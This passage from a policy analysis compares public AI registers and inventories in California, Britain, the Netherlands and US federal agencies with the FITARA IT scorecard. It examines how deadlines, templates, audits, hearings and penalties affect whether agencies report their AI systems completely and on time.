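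The public register listed about 5% of the 433 systems, or roughly 22. The organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

The register listed only a couple of dozen AI systems from central government, each with a description. Checking every entry would have revealed nothing about the other 95% of systems. The survey also turned a suspicion that the register was incomplete into a number that a member of parliament could put to a minister. The risk figure would have been just as hard to find in the register, because an agency that hasn't assessed a system is unlikely to have written an entry for it.

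But the 5% figure probably makes the register look worse than it was. The auditors counted every AI system, including experiments and minor office tools, while the register gives priority to systems that affect people. If only a fifth of the 433 systems (about 87) belonged in the register, its coverage would be about 25%. That is still poor, but it would mean that a minority of organizations were taking part rather than hardly any.

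The Dutch count was not fully independent either, because the auditors relied on what organizations told them. A system that headquarters had never heard of would be missing from both the survey and the register. But the auditors asked about all AI, whatever its risk, so officials only had to say whether a system existed. To fill in the register, they have to judge whether the system matters, and can reasonably decide that it doesn't.

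The register has grown since the survey, to roughly a thousand entries during 2025, and the government aimed to have ministries' high-risk systems in it by the end of that year. The total does not measure coverage, because many entries come from municipalities, which the survey did not cover, and some describe simple rule-based calculations that the auditors would not have counted as AI.

### Scope, enforcement and the cost of leaving a system out

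| | California | Britain | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| What belongs on the register | Systems that assist or replace decisions with significant effects on people | Tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or deal with the public directly | High-risk AI and other algorithms that affect people, as a priority |
| Legal basis | State law | Government policy | Government policy |
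| Who decides whether a system counts | The agency | The department | The organization |
| Who checks | The Department of Technology, for systems that agencies report | The technology department, when it reviews larger AI purchases | Nobody routinely, though the national auditors surveyed AI use in 2024 |
| Penalty for leaving a system out | None | None stated, but it could complicate a purchase | None |
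| Coverage rate | 0% in the first inventory, at most 75% in the second | About 9% in March 2024 | About 5% in 2024 |

The rates in the table are not comparable because each has a different kind of denominator. California's 75% is based on eight systems that someone happened to name, and the Dutch 5% on a survey of 70 organizations. If auditors asked California's agencies the Dutch survey's question, the state's rate would very likely fall.

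Having a law made less difference than might be expected. California's statute includes a definition and requires a yearly report to legislators, but the state's first inventory was empty. Britain has only a policy. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *DSIT sets terms for government transparency in use of AI* objected that the mandate lacks a statutory basis and leaves departments to interpret its scope. Both complaints are fair, but the second would apply equally to California's law. Britain's register improved after a committee asked about it and the government set a date.

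Agencies also have little to gain from registering a system. In California, staff must explain in each entry what the system decides, what alternatives they considered and how people can contest the result, and the entry invites questions from reporters. An agency that leaves a system out faces no consequences unless somebody notices. CalMatters noticed in 2025 that the corrections and employment departments had left systems out. The departments were somewhat embarrassed and reported the systems the following year. Press attention worked because both systems were already well known, and it would do little for a scoring tool at a small agency that no journalist has heard of.

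Britain's spending check is the only one of these arrangements that puts money at stake. A department that wants approval for a large AI purchase has a reason to get its records in order. But the check applies only above a spending threshold, so it can miss cheap tools and features added by updates to software the department already owns. It also misses tools a department bought years ago, unless the department needs more money for them. The government has not said what happens to a purchase that fails the check.

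The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a more direct consequence for failing to register. Once the relevant duties take effect, public bodies in the Netherlands and the other member states will have to register their use of most kinds of high-risk AI in an EU database, and they may not use a system that is missing from it. Entries on policing, migration and border control will go into a section that the public can't see. A system's supplier will usually be the first to judge whether it is high-risk, so a supplier that wants to avoid the Act's other requirements will have a reason to decide that it isn't.

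## Older mandates: the FITARA scorecard and reports to Congress

Britain's departments published most of their records after a parliamentary committee asked about them. The US House of Representatives put similar pressure on agencies over ordinary information technology for seven years, a longer track record than any AI register has. In December 2014 Congress passed the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA) to reduce waste and failure in government computing. From November 2015 a House subcommittee gave 24 large agencies letter grades about twice a year for how well they followed the law, and held hearings where officials answered for their grades.

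FITARA's reporting mandate is fairly similar to the one for AI inventories. Both mandates cover the same large agencies, though FITARA applies only in part to the Department of Defense. In both cases, agencies supply most of the data about themselves, OMB publishes it, and GAO checks some of it.

### From agency data to letter grades

The first scorecard had four components, which Harris (2022), in *Information Technology*, described to the subcommittee as GAO's director for the subject:

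- whether software projects deliver something usable in small stages, which the agency's chief information officer must certify
- how much risk the chief information officer reports in the agency's major IT investments
- how much the agency says it has saved by reviewing its IT for waste and duplication
- how far it has got in closing surplus data centers

The subcommittee later added components based on other laws and priorities, including software licenses, cybersecurity and the move off expiring telephone contracts. By the end of 2021 the scorecard had eight components. Five of them used data from the IT Dashboard, a public website that OMB launched in 2009 to show the cost, schedule and risk of major IT investments.

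According to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *COR Biannual Scorecard* (2022), committee staff chose the laws the scorecard covered and the scoring methods, and GAO collected the data and calculated the results. Harris told a hearing in December 2022 that 15 to 17 GAO staff worked on each edition.

Some components had fixed thresholds. In July 2022, for instance, an agency got an A for moving at least 81% of its telephone and internet services to the new contracts and an F for moving less than 54%. GAO graded two others, risk and savings, on a curve. It ranked the 24 agencies and gave the top eight an A, the next six a B, the next six a C, the next three a D and the last an F, however well that agency had done.

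The hearings could be brief. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's transcript of the fifteenth, *FITARA 15.0* (2023), lists five members present on December 15, 2022, with floor votes due half an hour after the hearing began. The chairman, Gerry Connolly, who had co-written the law, cut the opening statements short. He also said he knew of no precedent for so many hearings on one law.

The routine helped the committee recover some, but not all, of the data it had lost. OMB had stopped publishing some of the agencies' cybersecurity figures in 2021, so GAO had to base the July 2022 cybersecurity grades on inspectors general's assessments alone. Ten agencies failed the component, compared with none in December 2021. Members of both parties complained, and committee staff spent six months working with OMB on replacement figures. OMB posted them the day before the December 2022 hearing,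 but Harris said they still did not include the goals that the law requires.

### How the grades moved

The table combines GAO's count of agencies with an overall grade of C or better with later scorecards and press reports.

| Scorecard | Agencies with C or better, of 24 | Change that may have affected the grades |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 7 | First edition |
| December 2016 | 18 | |
| May 2018 | 15 | |
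| December 2019 | 22 | |
| July 2020 | 24 | |
| December 2021 | 24 | |
| July 2022 | 22 | Data center component dropped, cybersecurity data missing |
| December 2022 | 24 | Last edition with a hearing |
| September 2023 | 24 | |
| February 2024 | 21 | Cloud computing replaced data centers |
| September 2024 | 24 | |

Harris presented the early rise as evidence that the scorecards worked. Agencies improved on several components, but the overall grades also depended heavily on the scoring method. In July 2022 eight agencies' grades fell and one rose, but the committee calculated that under the previous edition's method four would have risen and none fallen. All 24 agencies passed in December 2022 even though 19 of them had an F for the telephone contracts.

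The sharpest rise in grades came in 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies contend with new metrics, another missing hearing for IT acquisition reform* (2024) reports one A, ten Bs, ten Cs and three Ds in February, and quotes Harris's warning that the new method made comparison with earlier editions difficult. In September there were 13 As, according to Government Executive's *Agencies score a record number of A's* (2024). The Department of Health and Human Services and the State Department both went from a D to an A in under eight months. Harris attributed most of the improvement to two components, cloud computing and the chief information officers' evaluations of investments. An agency can probably improve quickly on a component that tests whether it follows OMB's cloud guidance, but replacing old computer systems takes much longer than eight months.

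### What agencies saved and closed

In September 2024, Harris put the total savings at about $31.4 billion. GAO calculated this from agency reports, and the total includes cost avoidance, money that agencies say they would otherwise have spent. The reports go back to about 2012, so the savings average roughly $2.6 billion a year, or between 2% and 3% of federal IT spending.

Some of the increase came from changes in reporting. The committee scored savings by dividing an agency's reported total by its IT budget for the latest three years. Health and Human Services scored 0.4% in November 2017 and 25.3% six months later. It probably began to report savings it had already made, or counted them differently, since it can't have saved a quarter of three years' IT spending in half a year. By July 2022 the department accounted for 22% of the government-wide total.

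Data center closures were supposed to be easy to track. In 2016 Connolly called them "a very measurable item" and said, "You either consolidated or you didn't." The committee credits agencies with closing several thousand centers and saving about $5 billion between 2016 and 2021. GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2021) reports that agencies expected to have closed 230 centers over fiscal years 2019 and 2020, saving $1.1 billion. GAO had reviewed the agencies' inventories and savings documents, but it still presents these figures as the agencies' own reports.

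In June 2019, OMB narrowed the definition of a data center, and agencies dropped about 4,500 facilities from their inventories, nearly 20 times as many as the 230 they planned to close in those two years. They had reported 5,916 centers in 2018. The shorter inventories were a misleading measure of progress. GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2020) pointed out that many of the excluded facilities would keep running, and each was still a possible way in for an attacker. GAO recommended that agencies keep reporting them, but OMB had not acted on this by March 2021.

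Still, some of the closures were real, and they meet a stricter test than nearly anything in the AI cases, because closing a data center changes more than a document. It is less clear how much credit the scorecard deserves, since OMB was pushing agencies to consolidate data centers before FITARA and some of the closures would have happened without the grades.

### How agencies learned to score well

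The scorecard's risk component rewarded agencies for reporting more risk, because they tended to understate it. Under FITARA, if a chief information officer rates a major investment as high risk for four consecutive quarters, the agency must review the causes. That gives officials a reason to rate projects as safer than they are, and in 2016 GAO found that agencies had understated the risk of almost two-thirds of the investments it examined. In July 2022 the National Science Foundation got an A from the committee for rating all of its major IT spending as at risk, and NASA got the F for rating none.

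Agencies responded by increasing the share of IT dollars they flagged as needing more attention from 24% in 2015 to 61% in 2021. But by 2016, Ann Dunkin, the Environmental Protection Agency's chief information officer, had complained that making the agency's projects safer would lower its A grade for risk, Federal News Network reported. The component was a reasonable way to get officials to admit to problems in the first year or two, but it gave them no reason to fix them.

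The ratings are still unreliable. GAO's *IT Dashboard*, an audit published in October 2026, compared 53 ratings with the agencies' own risk documents. GAO agreed with 27 of the ratings, found more risk than the agencies had reported in 24 (45%) and less in two. The share that understated risk was somewhat lower than in 2016, but the difference may mean little because GAO examined different investments. Agencies had failed to update 21 of the 53 ratings on time.

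Self-certification raised some agencies' grades on the component for delivering software in stages. For four editions, GAO had no certifications and calculated the score from project dates instead. When the certifications returned in July 2022, NASA went from 16% to 100% and the Social Security Administration from 0% to 100%. Neither agency is likely to have transformed its software projects in seven months. Treasury, however, fell from 75% to 0%.

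Software licenses are the closest parallel to the AI inventories, because agencies had to keep a complete, current list of them. Only three of the 24 agencies had such a list when the subcommittee began grading them. All 24 did by December 2020, so the subcommittee removed the component from the scorecard. GAO later reviewed nine agencies and found that none had an adequate inventory. Harris called this "a real backslide" in Federal News Network's *Expensive software licenses still snare too many agencies*.

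Agencies may have let their lists lapse once nobody was grading them. GAO may also have been stricter in its later review, when it checked whether agencies tracked the licenses in use and compared them with purchase records. Some of the nine agencies did part of this. If the later review was stricter, the perfect score in 2020 was too generous. Either way, good grades for every agency did not justify ending the checks.

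### The end of the scorecard

After Republicans took control of the House in January 2023, they decided not to continue the scorecard. Connolly kept issuing it with GAO's help and discussed the results with agency officials at roundtables. Washington Technology's *Connolly releases new FITARA scores without usual committee hearing* (2023) quotes an explanation given at the first roundtable: "We could not allow a lapse in the scorecard."

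Connolly blamed Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee. A committee spokesperson replied that Mace's subcommittee had held a dozen hearings in the past year on IT, AI and cybersecurity. That is a fair defense of the subcommittee's workload, but hearings on different subjects don't bring the same agencies back to answer the same questions.

Agencies got their best grades ever in September 2024, after two editions of the scorecard without a hearing. This is weak evidence against the idea that hearings drove improvement, though each release still drew publicity, and officials may have expected the hearings to return.

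The last scorecard came out in September 2024, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in December 2025 that none had followed. By then Connolly had died, and Representative James Walkinshaw, who had been Connolly's chief of staff, was calling for a modernized version with stronger categories for AI and cybersecurity. Walkinshaw also wanted Congress to require agencies by law to supply the data. Democrats won the House in November 2026, and Walkinshaw wants the incoming majority to bring the scorecards back (Wakeman 2026, *Walkinshaw wants congressional oversight to include FITARA reboot*).

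A new scorecard might have less data to draw on. In April 2026 OMB announced that it was retiring the IT Dashboard and would replace it with a simpler system, but gave no date for the replacement. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, called the dashboard "a costly, inefficient process" (Bracken, 2026, *CIOs often underestimated investment risks on IT dashboard, GAO says*). The old data remain public, and agencies must still supply what statutes require. Barbaccia has a point, since ratings that nobody acts on waste the time of the people who write them. GAO had earlier recommended that OMB use the ratings to improve its oversight of troubled investments, but OMB had not done so.

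### Ordinary reports to Congress

Few reporting mandates get this much attention. According to the 2020 Congressional Research Service paper, the laws of a single two-year Congress contained more than 3,000 reporting requirements. A committee could hold regular hearings on only a handful of them.

Congress has tried to reduce the number of reports it requires. The Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995 ended most of the recurring reports on a list that the clerk of the House had compiled in 1993. The cut-off came in May 2000, after a short postponement, and Congress exempted reports it wanted to keep. The approach was sensible because a report ended unless someone argued for keeping it. But the Act covered only those on the list, and Congress went on creating new ones. The Defense Department's total nearly tripled between 2000 and 2020.

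Congress has also set expiry dates for individual mandates. FITARA's data center reporting was due to end in October 2018. Congress extended it to 2020 and then to 2022, when the committee was already preparing for it to lapse. Congress will have to decide by February 2028 whether to extend the AI inventory law, which has a five-year limit.

The Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act of 2022 created a public portal for reports to Congress because outsiders often could not find reports that agencies had delivered. A portal can show that a report arrived, but without a complete list of the reports due, nobody can calculate how many are late or never arrive.

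The scorecard differs from ordinary reports mainly in how many people notice when information is missing. When OMB's cybersecurity figures went missing, the gap showed up in a table that 24 agencies and a committee were waiting to read, and members questioned an OMB official about it in public. When an ordinary report fails to arrive, as may have happened with the Pentagon's report on autonomous weapons, usually only the staff who asked for it would notice, and some of them will have left by then.

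### Do hearings change what agencies do?

The best-known attempt to measure this is legal scholar Brian Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018), which examines when committees hold oversight hearings and whether agencies behave differently afterwards. According to *Feinstein on Congressional Oversight of the Executive Branch*, a post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, the data come from inspectors general's semiannual reports, annual lists of agencies' top management challenges, and editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Feinstein calls the agency failings collected from these sources infractions, and only some of them led to a hearing.

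The study compares infractions that had a hearing with similar ones that did not. In a working-paper version, Feinstein reports that infractions with a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur. If 40 of every 100 infractions would recur without a hearing, about 33 would recur with one. That reduction is worth a few hours of a committee's time, but hearings would not prevent most recurrences.

The comparison is reliable only if the problems that got hearings were otherwise similar to those that did not. Committees choose their subjects, and they may choose problems that the agency is already embarrassed about and starting to fix, which would make hearings look more effective than they are. Choosing the worst and most stubborn problems would have the opposite effect. Researchers can match cases only on features that someone recorded. A problem can also disappear from audit reports and editorials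 because the auditors and editors moved on.

Newer work uses a firmer measure of agency performance. Ban and Hill's *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* matches hearings to improper payments, the money that agencies wrongly pay to contractors and beneficiaries. Congress has been trying to reduce these payments since the early 2000s, so researchers can follow the same problem over many years instead of relying on whether someone wrote about it again.

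### How far this carries over to AI

Agencies respond to repeated public grading, and that part of the FITARA record probably applies to AI. The 24 agencies completed their software license inventories while the subcommittee was grading them. OMB's combined file of AI use cases would be enough to grade agencies on, for example, the share of deployed high-impact systems with complete answers about risk. Most entries for those systems had gaps in early 2026, so agencies would have room to improve.

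Agencies could also improve their grades by deciding that their worst-documented systems are not high-impact, which would raise their share of complete entries and be easier than fixing problems. OMB's redefinition removed 4,500 data centers from view, even though auditors could visit them. AI use cases are much easier to redefine, because agencies decide where one use ends and another begins. NASA's total number of reported use cases jumped when OMB changed its rule on research.

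The committee's practice of rewarding agencies for reporting more risk might help with this, since the agencies that label the fewest systems as risky would get the worst grades. But agencies differ in how much risky AI they have. The Department of Veterans Affairs would do well because it runs hospitals, and NASA would do badly because it mostly doesn't make decisions about individuals. Dunkin's objection would also apply, because an agency that retired a dangerous system would lose points.

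The larger obstacle is that AI has no established measure comparable to dollars saved or buildings closed. FITARA's savings figures are rough, but they measure something that taxpayers want and both parties could support. Useful measures for AI would be the number of people a system wrongly flagged or how long they waited for a correction, but OMB's form requires neither. A grade based on the current form would reward boilerplate, such as ICE's answer about monitoring Mobile Fortify.

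Feinstein's result is also harder to apply to AI because every case in the study began with an infraction that an auditor or editorial writer had already identified. AI infractions are often hard to find, and a hearing can't make a problem less likely to recur if nobody has found it. To get the same effect, a committee would need findings like the one GAO produced at the IRS by comparing inventory entries with technical documents.

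Good FITARA grades don't seem to have made agencies good at reporting their AI. The US Agency for International Development had the only A in July 2022, but at about that time it sent OMB an AI inventory that included research projects by mistake, and it published no list. The Justice Department had a C-, one of the lowest grades that month, yet GAO found it was one of only three agencies with AI that had listed it properly and written every required plan. It helped that Justice had only four entries to get right.

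## Which design features made a difference

The FITARA scorecard had most of the features that people propose for AI reporting. Agencies had regular dates and common measures, GAO checked some of the data, and a House subcommittee questioned officials about their grades in public. None of the AI mandates has had all of these features.

The table compares the cases and shows whether each one's reports came on time, whether they were complete and accurate, and whether anyone changed a system because of them. "Funding" covers only money or staff assigned to the reporting. Homeland Security, SBA and the IRS follow the same federal rules, so "same" in their rows refers to the redesigned federal inventories.

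| Case | Deadline | Template | Scope | Independent check | Named reader | Penalty | Funding | Hearing | On time? | Complete and accurate? | System changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal inventories, 2021–2023 | Yearly | Basic | AI, except research and sensitive uses | GAO | OMB | None | None known | None known | Some missing | 5 of 20 agencies complete | None known |
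| Federal inventories, 2024–2026 | Yearly | Detailed, with menus | Similar, plus a risk label | GAO, in part | OMB | Stop high-impact AI that lacks safeguards | None known | None known | Some late | Gaps in most deployed high-impact entries | Some retired, cause unproven |
| Homeland Security | Same | Same | Same | GAO, inspector general, lawsuits | Same | Same | None known | None known | April update two months late | Omissions, then wrong statuses | CISA now measures one tool's errors |
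| SBA | Same | Same | Same | GAO, inspector general | Same | Same | None known | None known | Four years missing, then 43 days late | Fraud pilot missing | None known |
| IRS | Same | Same | Same | GAO, inspector general | Same | Same | None known | None known | Slow to add new uses | Problems in 62 entries | Duplicates retired, cause unproven |
| Pentagon inventory, 2021 | 120 days | Contents set by Congress | All AI activities | GAO | Four committees | None | None known | None known | Yes, or days late | Incomplete | None known |
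| Pentagon weapons report | December 31, 2025 | Contents set by Congress | Autonomous weapons | None known | Defense committees | None | None known | None known | Not public | Not public | None known |
| California | Yearly | Survey | Systems that assist or replace decisions | Technology department, for reported systems | Legislative committees | None | None known | None known | Filed in 2025 and 2026 | No systems, then six | None known |
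| Britain | Set in 2025 | Standard record | Tools with significant influence | Audit office survey, spending reviews | Public Accounts Committee | Possible trouble with large purchases | None known | January 2025 | Slow, then met the date | About 9% coverage in 2024 | None known |
| Netherlands | Target of end of 2025 | Common register | High-risk AI first | Court of Audit | The public | None | None known | None known | No legal duty | About 5% coverage in 2024 | None known |
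| FITARA scorecard | Twice a year | Fixed measures | 24 agencies | GAO | House subcommittee | Public grade | 15 to 17 GAO staff per edition | Until 2022 | Mostly | Some risks understated | Data centers closed |

Eleven cases are too few to separate the effects of eight features, especially when several cases share the same rules. The selection is also lopsided because nearly every case has an independent check, partly because there is little evidence of a report's accuracy without one, as with the Pentagon's weapons report. Comparing the same agency or register before and after a change is more informative, although something else usually changed at the same time.

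### Deadlines

Federal agencies miss about half of the deadlines that Congress sets for them. In *Compelling Compliance*, Sylvester (2024) counts more than 1,400 missed deadlines between 1995 and 2014. Sylvester's extreme example is the REAL ID Act of 2005, which set standards for driver's licenses. When Sylvester wrote, agencies were due to start rejecting noncompliant licenses in May 2025, 17 years after the first deadline. Agencies sometimes never issue a required regulation, according to Bertelli and Doherty (2019) in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*. SBA likewise never issued its public inventories for 2021 through 2024.

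Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, found that deadlines make agencies act only modestly faster. Even that may overstate the effect, because Congress tends to put deadlines on more significant actions, which agencies might have hurried anyway. The study is only a rough guide to inventories, because it covers regulatory decisions, which usually take much longer than compiling a list.

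Agencies meet deadlines set by courts more often than those set by Congress. *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington policy institute, reports that agencies meet almost 80% of court-ordered deadlines. This may be because the groups that sued often monitor the agency afterwards. Judges may also set easier deadlines, after hearing from the agency how long the work will take.

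Few people are in a position to sue over a late AI inventory. The R Street Institute points out that Congress is often the only party harmed by a missed deadline, and since it can't in practice sue the agency, its only option is to pass another law. In response to GAO's audit of SBA, for example, a House member introduced a bill that would give the agency 45 days to send Congress a plan.

Congress can set a nonbinding time frame or a hard deadline, as the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains. The inventory law sets neither for agencies, so OMB picks the dates. OMB does not penalize late filing, so its deadlines are useful mostly because they let others see when an agency is late. GAO and the press could report that SBA was late in 2026 because OMB had set a date and the inventory was missing from SBA's website. Congress set a firm date for the Pentagon's weapons report,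 but the public can't see whether the report arrived and so can't tell whether it was late.

A deadline can also lower quality. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies under a deadline are more likely to issue a rule first and take public comments afterwards. They also argue that deadlines move staff away from work that has no due date. AI inventories seem to show a similar pattern, with fields marked "in process" for systems already in use.

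*A Race for the Regs*, a study of public laws from 1995 to 2014, proposes that rulemaking deadlines should work better when one party controls Congress and the White House, because the two then want the same things. If so, the next two years are a poor time for Congress to rely on deadlines, since Democrats take over the House in January 2027 under a Republican president. The inventory law expires a year later, and Congress could add a deadline for agencies if it renews the law.

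### Templates

Standard answer choices fixed the blank and irregular answers that made the first inventories hard to use. In 2022, 40% of entries had no usable answer about the system's stage, while GAO's later study of generative AI gives a stage for every use it covered. The template is probably much of the reason, but GAO had also gone back to the agencies about the generative AI entries, and by then every agency had to have a chief AI officer.

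The new risk questions had worse results. Most came with menus, yet more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses had gaps in early 2026. A menu makes blanks easy to find and fill, but someone still has to return incomplete files to the agencies. OMB's instructions for 2025 say it will review submissions with agencies against the required fields, but it published the combined file with the gaps in it.

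When agencies do fill in the fields, their answers can become uniform, as ICE's did for its facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify. The January 2026 entry, in which ICE acknowledged gaps, was less complete than the June entry but more useful.

Free text is not necessarily better, because officials wrote plenty of boilerplate in the open fields of earlier inventories, and menus at least let a reader sort thousands of entries. The problem is what OMB asks. Menus suit facts such as a system's stage. For testing and monitoring, OMB could ask for the date of the last test, the number of errors and a link to the results. An official could still give a misleading number, but an auditor could check it against the agency's records, which is hard to do with the word "sufficient".

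Templates also have no effect on systems that nobody enters in them. California's technology department received a fully completed spreadsheet with "no" in every row.

### Definitions of scope

The wording of a definition seems to matter less than who applies it. California's definition covers systems that assist a decision, which is broader than the federal "principal basis" test, but its agencies reported nothing in the first year. Britain's definition is also broad, and its register was nearly empty until ministers and Parliament pressed departments to fill it. Under all three definitions, the agency that runs a system decides whether it counts.

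Wording has some effect in borderline cases. OMB's 2025 instructions tell agencies that are unsure whether to report a use to "err on the side of inclusion". They have no similar rule for the high-impact label, and agencies decided that 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact were not. FedScoop found that most agencies' 2025 compliance plans adopted OMB's definition of high-impact, but that some agencies took much more elaborate steps than others to decide which uses met it.

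Brookings found that agencies had dropped 32 risk labels by 2025. The obvious explanation is OMB's narrower wording, but agencies may also have changed how they used some of the tools between the two inventories, or noticed that they had labeled too many tools in 2024.

Agencies were under-reporting their work long before AI. They must publish their planned regulations in the Unified Agenda so that politicians can monitor them. Two legal scholars, Jennifer Nou and Edward Stiglitz, compared the agenda with actual rulemaking from 1983 to 2014 and found that agencies substantially under-reported their rules. Critics thought agencies were hiding rules from political opponents, while others blamed changing priorities and unforeseen events. People now offer similar explanations for AI uses missing from agency reports.

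Nou and Stiglitz built their data from the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, where agencies publish their proposed and final rules. This gave them a complete list to compare with the Agenda. Researchers studying AI have no such list, because agencies don't have to publish a notice before they start using an AI system. To find out what an inventory has missed, researchers need a survey, a lawsuit or a search of contracts.

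The Dutch auditors asked about all AI, whatever its risk, which partly solves this problem. But their method produces a longer list with more trivial entries, which someone then has to sort.

### The comply-or-stop date

OMB's rule for high-impact AI has the only severe penalty in the table. Agencies had to put the safeguards in place by April 3, 2026, or stop using the system.

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. Six of those it named had met the requirements: the Labor Department, NASA, Veterans Affairs, the State Department, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency. Others had reclassified uses or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Veterans Affairs is the most important of the six because it reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses. NASA had one, and the Labor Department's new inventory lists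 one.

The Labor Department was the most explicit about stopping AI uses. "Any use case that did not meet federal standards has been paused or discontinued," a spokesperson told FedScoop. The statement does not name a system, and it would be true even if the department had found nothing to stop.

After the date, Homeland Security filled in most of the missing risk answers in its entries and retired four tools, three of them high-impact. It also moved other tools into categories where it no longer had to answer. So the date probably prompted agencies to work on their entries, but some of that work was relabeling.

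It is harder to show that the date stopped any system. Agencies routinely retire AI, and about 9% of the entries in the 2025 lists were retired uses, most of them presumably dropped well before April. Bad press or poor performance could also explain some retirements, such as that of Hurricane Score, which ICE had used to rate immigrants' risk of absconding. OMB could settle many of these cases by adding one field to the form for agencies to explain why they retired a system.

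The penalty is weaker than it sounds because each agency applies it to itself. The IRS expected to finish its impact assessments about seven months after the deadline, and there is no sign that it switched anything off in the meantime. When a court sets a deadline, the people who sued watch whether the agency meets it. OMB could do the same here. Britain's technology department comes closer to this kind of outside check because it looks at transparency records when it reviews other departments' large purchases. There is no public example yet of a purchase that failed for this reason.

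### Independent checks

SBA published its first inventory 18 months after GAO began its audit. The audit may have helped, but OMB's deadline and a new chief information officer could also explain the publication.

The audit's effect on what outsiders knew is much clearer. It revealed an unreported fraud model and an unpublished list of 21 uses, and the inspector general then found the missing fraud pilot. Outsiders could not have learned any of this from SBA's website.

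GAO's audits are slow, though. Its SBA audit took 20 months, and its first audit of the federal inventories took about as long. Agencies publish a new inventory every year under rules that often change, so GAO's reports usually describe a list that the agency has already replaced.

### When agencies do not answer the auditors

Auditors also depend on agencies to hand over records, and in 2025 and 2026 several agencies did not. The most visible case was GAO's audit of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). President Trump created DOGE in January 2025 to modernize federal technology, and told agency heads to give it prompt access to all unclassified systems. Members of Congress asked GAO whether DOGE's teams had protected the data they could access.

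GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published on September 29, covers six agencies. The Education Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission, NOAA (the weather and oceans agency) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, but did not give GAO enough information to establish how much access the teams had. The Small Business Administration and Veterans Affairs did not answer the question about access. Only three of the six agencies provided any documents on whether the teams had followed security rules, and those documents were limited. After 18 months, GAO could not determine whether the data had been safe.

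The agencies gave various reasons for withholding records, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026). Three cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. The consumer bureau complained of "an undue burden on its operations". NOAA's general counsel said GAO lacked authority to do an audit at the request of a ranking member, the senior member of a committee's minority party. NOAA was one of two agencies that challenged GAO's authority, according to DiMolfetta's *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (2026). GAO replied that it had a clear right to the records and had routinely obtained such information from these and other agencies.

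The objection about ranking members does not explain which agencies cooperate. Two ranking members requested GAO's audit of SBA's AI reporting, and SBA answered the auditors' questions while ignoring questions about DOGE. But OMB declined to meet the auditors for a September 2025 review of AI requirements, which GAO had started on its own initiative. It seems more likely that agencies resist when a subject is politically sensitive. The audit of SBA's AI reporting was not very sensitive, but an audit of ICE's facial recognition might be.

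GAO learned much more from agencies that answered. At the Treasury bureau that makes the government's payments, it found that officials had not fully applied their security controls and that a DOGE team member had failed to secure information properly, and it made six recommendations. At the National Labor Relations Board, it found no evidence that DOGE staff had entered the systems in question. GAO mentions both results in the September report. An agency that doesn't answer avoids such recommendations but also gives up the chance to be cleared.

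In another 2026 review, GAO asked for DOGE staff's ethics training and financial disclosure records, but ten agencies and the Executive Office of the President did not respond, according to Defense One (2026). NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026) reports that GAO's leaders described "significant access issues" at a staff meeting in May. They named OMB, SBA, and the departments of Commerce, Education, and Housing and Urban Development as particularly uncooperative. Delays also make each audit more expensive.

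GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told NOTUS that "for most of our work, we're getting what we need". GAO does not count how many audits run into trouble, so there is no way to test her claim. Agencies have resisted GAO before. President Biden's Education Department delayed its answers, and GAO got them only after members of Congress intervened.

The list of uncooperative agencies is worrying for AI reporting because it includes OMB, which collects the inventories, and Veterans Affairs, which has nearly half of the high-impact uses. If Veterans Affairs responded to an AI audit as it did to the DOGE one, GAO could not check whether the department's safeguards exist. Public inventory entries would then matter more, since outsiders can read them without anyone's cooperation. When the consumer bureau would not help with an earlier audit, GAO's analysts had to search court filings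 and press releases. An inventory would have given them a list of systems to start from, but not the test results.

GAO also needs people who can interpret such results. Its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 includes a goal to "assess the use and oversight of artificial intelligence", and it wants to streamline hiring in AI and data science (Will, 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*). Many people have left GAO's own IT unit, so the first hires may only replace them.

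### Readers who ask questions

Britain's register is the best evidence that a named reader matters. It grew from 33 records in January 2025, when the Public Accounts Committee questioned officials about it, to 125 by spring 2026.

The register may have been about to grow anyway. The government only published its rules on scope in December 2024, and departments couldn't easily finish their records before then, so some of the early growth probably came from the publication of the rules. The firm completion date that the government set in its reply to the committee's report is better evidence of the committee's influence.

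Naming a report's readers in the law does not ensure that they will scrutinize it or that it will be complete. California's technology department reports to legislative committees, but news reporters were the ones who challenged its empty first inventory. The Pentagon delivered its 2021 inventory almost exactly on time to four committees that control its budget and policy, which suggests that powerful readers help get reports delivered on time, but the inventory was still incomplete.

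Hearings give agencies a reader and a fixed date, and can cause them some embarrassment. The FITARA record and Feinstein's study both suggest that hearings help, though the effect Feinstein measured is moderate. No committee has yet held regular hearings on the AI inventories, so nobody knows how agencies would respond.

### Money and staff

The 2022 inventory law includes no money for the inventories, and there seems to be no official estimate of what they cost. If each of the 3,611 entries for 2025 took a full working day to collect, check and enter, the work would occupy about 14 people for a year. The real figure could easily be several times higher, because officials also have to ask hundreds of offices that turn out to have no AI, and the safeguards for high-impact uses take much longer than an entry. It would still be small for a government that spends more than $100 billion a year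 on information technology.

The total amount of work matters less than the fact that a few people in each agency do it, because the inventory suffers when they leave. The closest evidence to a test of staffing comes from the IRS, which stopped checking each entry for quality after its inventory team lost most of its staff in 2025. The staff losses are the most direct explanation, although OMB also changed its form that year and the IRS had more uses to list.

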